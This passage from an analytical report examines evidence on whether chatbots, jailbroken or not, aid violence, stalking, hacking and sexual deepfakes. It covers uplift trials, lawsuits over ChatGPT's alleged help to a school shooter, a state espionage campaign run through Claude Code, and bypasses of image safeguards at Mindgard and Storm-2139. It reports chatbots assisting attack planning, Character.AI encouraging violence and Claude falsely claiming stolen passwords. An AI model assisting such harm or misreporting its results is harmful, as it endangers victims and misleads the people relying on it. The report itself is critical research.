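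Reflection AI's trial was much smaller and had no internet-only group. Before releasing the open-weight model Beam, the company recruited 20 people without a science background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with no other source of help. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85 percent of that group's total.

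Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could compare the two models only with each other. The zeros do suggest that a typical person with no scientific training makes no progress in five hours with either model. The score of 56 deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because one capable person is enough to carry out an attack, so the best results in a group may matter more than the average. A trial with ten people per group provides very little evidence about how often such results occur.

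The company used the trial to judge whether Beam would add to the risk from open-weight models that people can already download. This comparison can miss a gradual rise in total risk.

### What the trials have not tested

None of these trials compared a jailbroken chatbot with the same chatbot used normally. Such a trial would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with a jailbroken chatbot. The difference in results between the last two groups would show what the jailbreak added. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) similarly criticizes biology tests in general for not identifying which part of the system between the user and the model, such as a safeguard, changed the answer.

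The existing trials offer only hints about the effect of refusals. In OpenAI's trial, the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The experts gained more, but they also knew more biology and asked more detailed questions, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference was due to refusals.

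RAND gave every team with a model some guidance on jailbreaking. Teams using the first model found it hard to get past its refusals and often went back to Google. The second model refused much less often, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Their plans scored 2.96 on average, compared with 3.64 for teams using the first model. With four teams per model, the difference is too small to mean much, but it fits the evidence that getting a model to answer doesn't guarantee a good answer.

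RAND also added a team skilled at jailbreaking, which got the highest score of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues read its chat logs and found that jailbreaking had not contributed and that the team had done well mainly by reading published research carefully. Its score also did not go through the graders' formal discussion, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

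The AI users in the laboratory trial had models with the companies' safety filters switched off. This gave them roughly what a completely successful jailbreak would, without the time it takes to find one or the loss of accuracy that some jailbreaks cause. For mid-2025 models, the trial's results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much a jailbreak would help a novice with laboratory work. An ordinary chatbot would have answered some of the same questions, so the jailbreak itself would add even less.

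No participant was known to want to hurt anyone, and those who played attackers did so as part of a job or a study. A real attacker might work for years, ask friends for help, or panic and give up. He would also have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention, while participants in the laboratory trial were given theirs. It is hard to say whether paid volunteers do better or worse than real attackers would.

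Paying people to attend also hides one of the main ways a chatbot might increase crime, which is by keeping people from giving up. In the laboratory trial, 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Most people trying to teach themselves laboratory work at home would probably have stopped long before that, so the trial would have missed most of this effect. More of the AI users did start each task, which hints at it.

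The trials also focused on weapons that could kill large numbers of people. They did not measure whether a chatbot helps someone defraud a pensioner, stalk a former partner or break into an employer's computers. It would be a mistake to apply the poor laboratory results to such crimes. Fraud and hacking consist largely of writing and computer work, and in that respect they resemble the desk-based tasks, on which novices gained a lot.

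## Violence, stalking and computer crime against other people

Unlike the uplift trials, criminal cases and lawsuits involve people who wanted, or allegedly wanted, to hurt somebody. Four facts matter in each case: what the chatbot supplied, whether the user bypassed a safeguard or simply asked, whether the material was already public, and whether there is evidence that it changed the outcome. Investigators rarely publish all four. Many of these chats are known publicly only through lawsuits, and a complaint gives one side's account and quotes messages that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose.

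### The Las Vegas explosion and the Finnish stabbing

On January 1, 2025, a US soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself before the blast, and seven other people had minor injuries. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that he had used ChatGPT to find guidance on explosives and evading the police. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. Neither the article nor OpenAI's statement mentions a jailbreak.

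In its reply, OpenAI doesn't address how much work ChatGPT saved him. It may have saved him very little, because he was in the Army's special forces and had more relevant training than almost any other user. Nothing in either account suggests he would have failed or given up without a chatbot.

In May 2025 a much less experienced attacker, a 16-year-old, stabbed three female classmates at a school in Finland. The teenager had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to a Global Network on Extremism and Technology analysis cited in Security Management. The Security Management article doesn't say whether the chatbot ever refused. Editing a manifesto can look like ordinary schoolwork if the text is vague enough, so a jailbreak may not have been necessary.

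The manifesto was new text, so a search engine could not have supplied it. But the analysis found that the attack shared hallmarks of other violent misogynist incidents, which suggests that the attacker got at least some of the ideas elsewhere. A stabbing also requires little technical knowledge. If the chatbot made a difference, it probably did so by giving the teenager something to work on for months. It is equally possible that the teenager had already decided to attack and the months of editing only reflected that decision, and the chat log would look much the same in either case.

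### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother and then attacked a nearby secondary school. She killed eight people in all and wounded 27 before killing herself, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government have sued OpenAI. An amended complaint made public on December 8, 2026, quotes her chats at length.

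According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised her on firearms and helped her fix a fault in a homemade gun part that she apparently used in the attack. On the day of the attack, it allegedly answered a question about the timing of school shootings.

Much of the rest was fiction and flattery. According to the complaint, ChatGPT wrote stories and a screenplay in which she killed people, as well as a news report and an encyclopedia-style article about an imaginary shooting. *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, adds that ChatGPT allegedly invented an online fan group that praised her. The plaintiffs say this material fed her impulses, which would mean it contributed to the deaths without teaching her anything.

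ChatGPT refused some requests, but the complaint alleges that she could get past a refusal very easily. If so, some of the output came from a jailbreak in the sense used here, though it took no skill. ChatGPT apparently answered other requests without resistance. OpenAI closed her account in June 2025 after flagging it for discussion of gun violence. About two days later she was using another account, which she had opened in March 2024. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT then advised her on how to avoid detection.

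OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company, in its motion, accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times.

Those figures are useful context for a complaint that quotes the worst messages, but they don't show how often ChatGPT complied, or with what. Even after 1,800 refusals, one piece of practical advice may be all a person needs. The figures also suggest that OpenAI's systems had plenty of warning. She had written about wanting to carry out a "historical shooting" as early as December 2024. If the refusals were spread over the 14 months between then and the attack, they averaged about four a day.

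At least some of the practical information was probably public. Newspapers and researchers have written extensively about past school shootings, and hobbyists discuss gun parts online. But fixing a fault means applying general knowledge to one person's description of the problem, and the stories and praise did not exist until she asked for them.

It is much harder to tell whether any of this changed the outcome. The exchange about the gun is the most promising evidence. If the full logs show that the gun failed before she asked and worked after she followed the answer, a court could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT helped her equip herself. That still wouldn't show that she would have called off the attack if ChatGPT had refused.

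If US prosecutors are right, ChatGPT was not the shooter's only source of encouragement. They have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with the shooter for months beforehand, gave her advice, and agreed to livestream the attack and not to call the police. The shooter's ChatGPT logs can't show how much of her determination came from that friendship.

She may have used other chatbots too. The plaintiffs say that updates to ChatGPT in fall 2025 made violent content easier for her to get, while OpenAI says they made it harder. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that the company told the court she complained about the new version after a run of safe replies and wrote that she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

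If that is accurate, it supports the argument that people will go elsewhere when one chatbot refuses them. It would also mean that ChatGPT's logs may cover only a small part of her preparations in the final months. But her use had been very heavy, so even after a large drop she could still have had many conversations with ChatGPT, and the complaint alleges one on the day of the attack.

OpenAI might also have affected the outcome by calling the police when it closed the first account. It didn't call them because it decided that she had shown no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold it then used. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologized for that decision. The complaint alleges that the company's threat specialists had urged it to report her. OpenAI's legal position is that it has no special duty to warn, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable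 person. A police visit could have failed too, but it would have been a much bigger intervention than another refusal.

According to the complaint, when the shooter asked how it felt to help inflict trauma, ChatGPT's reply included the words "I know what I'm helping with." A language model generates text that fits the conversation, and this question invited an answer that sounds like a confession. ChatGPT should not have gone along with such a disturbing premise, but its reply isn't evidence that the system had identified a real attack and chosen to assist it.

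Other lawsuits make similar claims. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a personalized plan to murder him. AI companies facing such suits have also argued that a chatbot's output is free speech and that product liability law doesn't apply to it.

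### A stalking case in California

In April 2026 a woman in California sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She alleges that the chatbot generated false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleges that ChatGPT fueled his delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats.

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge did not find that her allegations were true. He issued a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant quickly to prevent harm while a case is pending.

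The article doesn't describe a jailbreak. A chatbot may not refuse a request to write up somebody's behavior in clinical language, because it can't check whether the events happened. According to the lawsuit, an automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it, but a human reviewer restored it the next day, even though the chats named people he was targeting.

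OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. The woman, who sued a day later, disputes that timing. She alleges that she had already sent the company a notice of abuse and that it did nothing.

The man could not have found the alleged reports with a search engine, because they were invented and were about one named woman. The right comparison is with what he could have written himself. He could have sent her colleagues an angry letter, but they might have ignored it. A document that reads like a psychologist's assessment is more likely to frighten an employer, and most people would struggle to write a convincing one.

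ChatGPT is easier to connect to this harm than to a shooting, because he allegedly used its output to hurt her. Lawyers can compare the reports her colleagues received with the text in his logs. If they match, ChatGPT wrote the documents, though lawyers could still argue about whether he would have found another way to humiliate her.

Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors brought four felony counts, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was found incompetent to stand trial, and the lawsuit says he left a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state. Someone that ill might have become violent without a chatbot, but he might also have been unusually easy for one to influence. The reported facts fit both explanations.

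The woman's lawyers asked for the man's account to be blocked because they feared he would go straight back to ChatGPT. A block is worth having, but the Tumbler Ridge shooter was using another account within about two days. A block would also not stop the man from using another company's chatbot.

### Ten chatbots and 18 scenarios

Several of the offenders above may not have needed a jailbreak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested how often chatbots would help a would-be attacker who did not try to bypass their safeguards.

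Between November and December 2025, testers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. The testers included clues to a violent motive in their messages, such as racist remarks or the slang of misogynist forums, and then asked for practical information.

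CCDH concluded that eight of the ten were regularly willing to assist. Its report, *Killer Apps*, gives the following figures, which Security Management quotes:

- Perplexity assisted in 100 percent of its responses and Meta AI in 97 percent.
- Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the time.
- Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76 percent of its responses and was the only chatbot to do so consistently.

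Overall, the ten chatbots gave what CCDH called actionable assistance about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence 12 percent of the time. Most of the discouragement came from Claude. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence about 5 percent of the time on average.

Much of the assistance was public information. ChatGPT supplied a map of a high school campus, and Character.AI gave the address of a political party's headquarters. A search engine would find either in seconds, so the headline figure of 75 percent is a poor measure of how much risk the chatbots added. The results are still troubling because the chatbots gave this help after the user had hinted at violence, when a librarian would have hesitated.

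Character.AI's behavior was worse because it actively encouraged violence, which is a separate problem from providing information. It did so in seven cases, and in one it suggested using a gun on the head of a health insurance company. The number is small, but search engines don't normally encourage violence, so the baseline is close to zero.

Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test, and OpenAI also called the study flawed. Gizmodo found the results alarming but described them as limited in scope and statistical rigor. With only 18 scenarios, a few badly chosen ones could shift every chatbot's score. The test measured whether chatbots would help, and had no comparison group to show whether their answers would have made an attack more likely to succeed.

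The test also included no innocent users, so a chatbot that refused every question about schools or rifles would have scored perfectly while failing teachers and hunters. The figures therefore can't show whether Claude was better at recognizing danger or just quicker to refuse. They do show that a company could sell a popular chatbot that turned down most of these requests, which weakens any claim that other companies had no choice but to let theirs answer.

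A jailbreak would have added almost nothing on the most compliant chatbots, since there was hardly anything to bypass. It matters more on a chatbot like Claude, which usually refused. This may have changed since then. All four chatbots that GAO's investigators tested in spring 2026 resisted, although the investigators still got their plans.

### When the model does the work

In the violent cases, ChatGPT produced text, and a person had to act on it. Computer crime can work differently because a command that breaks into a server is itself text, and a computer can run it without anyone reading it first.

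Companies now sell models as agents, which can use other software, read the results and decide what to do next. Programmers use agents to find and fix faults in their code. A criminal can give an agent a target and let it look for weaknesses, write a program to exploit them, and try again if the program fails. The criminal doesn't need the manual skill that most of the novices in the laboratory trial lacked. Mistakes matter less too, because a failed command often produces an error message that the agent can use to correct itself.

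Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

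This was a jailbreak, since Claude's training should have led it to refuse. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers relied mostly on widely available security tools, and Claude added labor. A team limited by its own working time could attack five to ten times as many targets if an agent took over 80 to 90 percent of the work.

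That calculation may overstate the time Claude saved, because it assumes the saving equals Claude's share of the work. Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check its results, much as users of a jailbroken chatbot have to check its answers.

A state's hackers could probably have broken into some of these organizations without AI, as such groups have done for decades, but it is less likely that they could have attacked 30 of them with so little effort. The account comes from Anthropic, whose product they misused, and it names none of the victims, so outsiders can't easily check the success rate or Claude's share of the work. But Anthropic had direct records of what Claude did, and Claude carried out much of the attack itself, so no one has to guess whether the hackers followed its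 advice.

Because the hackers used a hosted model, Anthropic could also detect them, ban their accounts and warn the victims. Newer attackers are choosing models that make this harder. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency mainly blamed widely available attack software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Developers originally wrote much of this software for organizations to test their own defenses.

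An attacker who runs an open-weight model has no company account to lose. Someone who buys resold access uses a company's model, which may still refuse requests, but the company sees the reseller's account rather than the attacker's name. The NCSC's description doesn't separate these groups or give the number of attackers who needed a jailbreak. It is therefore good evidence that criminals use AI to hack, but it shows little about how much of the problem comes from jailbreaking.

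The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It still concluded that organizations that neglect basic security have less room for error, because AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The evidence for a rise in successful attacks was less clear earlier in the month. When the NCSC published its annual report on November 3, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of weaknesses AI was uncovering. The later statement doesn't necessarily contradict this, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often before they make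 much use of new ones, and reports from victims take time to arrive.

Defenders use AI too. Horne said it was helping companies find and fix weaknesses faster than ever, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These repairs protect only the organizations that install them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but thinks it unlikely to change their basic goals. By December the agency was describing a further jump in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

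### What individual cases can show

Journalists choose cases because they are unusual. The Las Vegas sheriff said the Cybertruck explosion was the first case he knew of in the United States where someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device, and the story was reported worldwide. An attacker who used a library book would not have attracted the same attention. Lawsuits also affect which cases become public, since relatives are more likely to sue when they can hold a large company responsible and quote from a chat log.

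The selection also leaves out cases that would make chatbots look better, because nobody reports it when ChatGPT talks a furious man out of attacking his neighbor. Some cases that would make them look worse are missing too, because police may never recover the chats of someone who used a private model, or may not think to look. Nobody can work out a rate from the remaining cases.

The widespread use of chatbots also makes it harder to tell whether they contribute to violence. Engadget cites a Pew survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used one. If chatbots had no effect on violence, and teenage attackers used them as much as other teenagers do, police would still find that about 64 of every 100 teenage attackers had used one. Finding that an attacker planned the crime with a chatbot is much more significant, but people plan things with whatever they normally use.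 Earlier attackers left search histories, and few people concluded that Google had caused the attacks.

A log records what someone typed and what came back. It can't show what they would have done if the chatbot had refused, and it may not even show whether they read the answer. Some evidence can narrow the gap:

- The person had tried and failed at a step, asked the chatbot, and then succeeded by following its answer.
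- The person copied a distinctive mistake that the chatbot had made.
- The output was itself the means of harm, like the false clinical reports or the commands that Claude ran.

By these standards, the evidence is strongest for the spying campaign. It could become strong for the stalking case if the documents match the logs. It is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where the alleged help with the gun part might meet the first standard, but the effect of the stories and praise would still be a matter of judgment. For Las Vegas and Finland, the published facts show little more than that the attackers used chatbots.

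Full chat logs would help, but companies have reasons to resist releasing them. OpenAI asked the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to keep the quoted chats sealed, citing privacy, the continuing police investigation and a federal law on electronic communications. The judge allowed only limited redactions. Until experts can study complete conversations, the public has only the messages that plaintiffs quote and the totals that OpenAI publishes, which each side selects to support its own case.

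## Sexual images and other material that does harm by being made

A fake nude of a particular woman doesn't exist until someone makes it, so the argument that a jailbreak only reveals public information fails for such images. Her ordinary photographs may be public, but the harm comes from the fake image made from them.

Jailbroken chatbots should be compared with the other tools that could make the same image, and with the skill and time those tools require. People have faked photographs with editing software for decades, but a convincing result took patience and some skill. "Nudification" sites and apps have removed most of that work. A user uploads a photo of a clothed person, and the software produces a version in which the person appears naked. The leading sites drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*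 (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many images people made, since one person may visit many times and another may leave without making any, but the sites are clearly not hard to find. People can also run image models without safeguards on their own computers, as they do with uncensored text models.

A man determined to make a fake nude of a colleague therefore has little need to jailbreak ChatGPT. A jailbreak adds risk mainly when it is used by people who would not have used the alternatives, such as a schoolboy who has a chatbot on his phone but wouldn't give his card details to a seedy website.

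Mistakes in a fake nude do little to protect the girl it depicts, because the picture can still harm her if her classmates recognize her.

### Who is harmed

The person in the image is the most obvious victim. If other people see it, she may face harassment, lose work or stop going to school. Telling people it is fake doesn't undo the humiliation. Whoever made it can also threaten to publish it unless she pays or sends real pictures.

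The harm is harder to identify if the maker never shows the image to anyone. One view is that the image resembles a private fantasy or a sketch kept in a drawer, which the law generally leaves alone. But people can copy, steal or leak a file, so the woman shown faces a risk that she didn't choose and may not know about. Many people would also say that the maker has wronged her by using her likeness in this way, even if she never finds out. British law punishes making such an image of an adult, while US federal law punishes only publishing it or threatening to.

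AI-made sexual images can harm real children in several ways. Someone may alter an innocent photo of a child, or use images of past abuse to adapt a model so that it produces more. Even an image of a child who doesn't exist can waste the time of investigators trying to identify and rescue real ones. That problem is growing, since YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a summary by a British legal charity, says AI-made material is often difficult to distinguish from images of real abuse.

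Impersonation, such as a forged confession or a cloned voice, usually has to be believed to do harm, whereas a fake nude can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it is fake. As with the false clinical reports in the California stalking case, the comparison is with what the user could have written or faked without help, and few people could imitate a neighbor's voice.

Safeguards are also easier to design for nudes than for impersonation. A letter in a head teacher's name may be a forgery, part of a school play or a draft that the head teacher asked for, and a chatbot can't distinguish between them. It also can't verify that a woman in a photo has agreed to appear naked, but few people have a good reason to ask for such an image, so a company that refuses every request will inconvenience far fewer legitimate users than if it refused every question about poisons.

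### Getting round the safeguards on image tools

Sexual writing is the most common restricted request in the older chatbot logs, but most of it is about fictional people. Many chatbots now also generate images, and researchers have shown that the safeguards on those images can fail.

In June 2026, the British security firm Mindgard told the BBC that it had got the public version of ChatGPT to produce sexualized and graphically violent images. OpenAI said it had acted to stop this after the BBC contacted it, according to the BBC report carried by Graphic Online, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard then made another image, and TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that Mindgard said it could still bypass the new safeguards. In July, the firm told Axios that the same jailbreak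 worked on Grok (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026).

Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from the publicity, which is a reason to be careful with its broader claims but not to dismiss the result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* reports that the BBC looked at examples of the images, and OpenAI added safeguards rather than denying the problem. A few successful attempts aren't enough to tell how often the safeguards fail, and OpenAI may have fixed the weakness since.

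The firm's researchers also warned that people could use the model to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). This would be a much more serious failure than producing a gruesome scene of invented people, which may distress viewers but doesn't harm anyone in the way a fake nude harms the person it depicts.

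In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group altered what the AI services could do and resold access, with detailed instructions for making restricted content. The output included intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft left the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading the material further.

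The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that the group got in using customers' login credentials it found exposed in public sources. Account bans were a poor safeguard because the accounts belonged to innocent customers. The network also spared its buyers the work of finding a jailbreak, since a few people who understood the system could bypass its safeguards once and sell the result to people who didn't.

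Microsoft alleged that six people built the tools and ten more used them to make prohibited images. It named four of the toolmakers, who were in Iran, England, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The court let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group, after which some members began blaming one another. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer people to the police.

These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case. Sixteen people is a small number, and it doesn't show how many images the group's customers made. But because the models ran on Microsoft's own service, the company could investigate what had happened and sue the group.

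### Grok, where users only had to ask

The largest known case of a chatbot producing sexualized images required no jailbreak. Grok has a public account on X, a social network owned by the same company, and users could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to change her clothes. The first examples surfaced in May 2025. The practice grew rapidly at the end of December, and on December 31 Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

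In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times the 311,762 from the previous nine days. Three groups estimated what share of Grok's images were sexual, including the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

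| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% | About 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The campaign group CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual poses. Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a conservative estimate. They had AI models sort the images, then checked a selection by hand.

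All three sorted images by how they looked, so they can't show how many depicted a real person who had not agreed. Some images may have shown invented people, or users who wanted a picture of themselves. Three million is therefore too high as a count of victims, but it also leaves out images that people made privately in Grok's separate app and website.

CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and from that estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH made its own judgment of which images were sexualized, and not all of them would meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

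Conger and colleagues compared the flood of Grok images with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. A sexual video takes more work to make than an edited photo and is usually more explicit, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in harm. But the forum had built its collection over years, and its users had gone looking for it, while Grok offered the same kind of tool for free to everyone on a major social network.

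The Grok episode is the best evidence available on whether people go elsewhere when a chatbot refuses them. Nudification sites already existed, but the number of images from Grok's account shot up when asking became easy and fashionable. The number fell sharply after X limited the feature to paying users on January 8. If everyone who wanted such images had already been getting them from other tools, there would have been no reason for the surge. The fall is weaker evidence, because the fashion might have faded anyway and some users probably moved to Grok's app, which had no such limit.

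In mid-January, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users of the app and website could still make sexual images in private. As of June, people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

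Without waiting to see whether the changes would work, Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by February 1, after the company promised or introduced further protections. Britain, Ireland, California and the European Union opened investigations, and Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law. In March three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that a Grok user had turned their photos into child sexual abuse material.

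In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, Oxford researcher Federica Fedorczyk calls the Grok case "just the tip of the iceberg" and treats it as part of a wider pattern of such tools and online misogyny. She argues that companies must build safeguards into these products from the start. The Grok case supports this, because the images were already public by the time X tightened its rules.

### Why removal is slow

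With most tools, a person makes an image and then decides whether to share it. On X, Grok posted the image in reply to the user's request, often under a woman's own photo, so strangers could save it before the victim had time to object.

Deleting the original post removes only one copy. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's finding that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still on X in mid-January. Some images could still be reached after X deleted the posts containing them. X was already being watched by investigators and journalists around the world, while someone whose picture is in a private group chat may not know whom to ask to remove it.

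Report Remove is a service for British under-18s who fear that a sexual image of them is online or soon will be. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these may not involve AI, since people can also alter photos with older software. The figure includes only children who discovered the image, knew of the service and were willing to use it.

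### AI-made child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it taken down, publishes the most widely cited counts. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Where analysts recorded age and sex, 98 percent of the images showed girls.

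Those figures leave out videos, which increased much faster in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for that year, up 14 percent on 2024. YJLC says that 3,443 of them were videos, an increase of 26,385 percent, which means the IWF had found only 13 the year before.

Together these numbers suggest that the IWF found fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024, when the total was about 7,000, nearly all stills. The rise in 2026 is real, but it looks steeper because 2025 was a low year. The counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. They are a minimum and can't show how much exists on private computers.

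Very little of this material can be publicly traced to mainstream chatbots, and the clearest link is to Grok. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 users of a dark web forum boasted of making sexual images of girls with Grok's image tool, and that IWF analysts found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from it. The source of those images is uncertain because an image doesn't always carry reliable evidence of which program made it.

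The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had first connected such images with chatbots a few months earlier. Its *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) describes 17 incidents on a site that offered harmless-looking chatbot characters to ordinary visitors but abusive ones to those who arrived by a particular route. The site served offenders and was not a mainstream chatbot that someone had jailbroken.

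The IWF's headline totals don't divide the images by tool, so nobody can tell from them what share came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or a private model. OpenAI's total for its reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children doesn't separate out those about images its models had produced. The published counts therefore don't prove that most of the worst material comes from private models, though it is reasonable to expect this because companies such as OpenAI report offenders.

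### What the law forbids, and whom it binds

Some laws punish the person who makes or shares an image, while others apply to the company that supplies the tool or the platform that hosts the image. The table compares the main rules in force in December 2026. The UK offences listed for images of adults apply in England and Wales.

| Law | User | Toolmaker | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Must not publish intimate fakes without consent, or threaten to | No specific duty | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
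| UK offences and Online Safety Act | Must not make or share intimate fakes of adults without consent, or any sexual abuse images of children | Must not make, adapt or supply models for child abuse images | Must assess the risk of illegal content and remove it |
| EU AI Act ban | Binds professional users, not private ones | Must not supply tools meant for such images, or tools without adequate safeguards | Not bound as a host; separate EU rules apply |

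The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI fake. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act doesn't punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it, although other federal laws cover sexual images of children.

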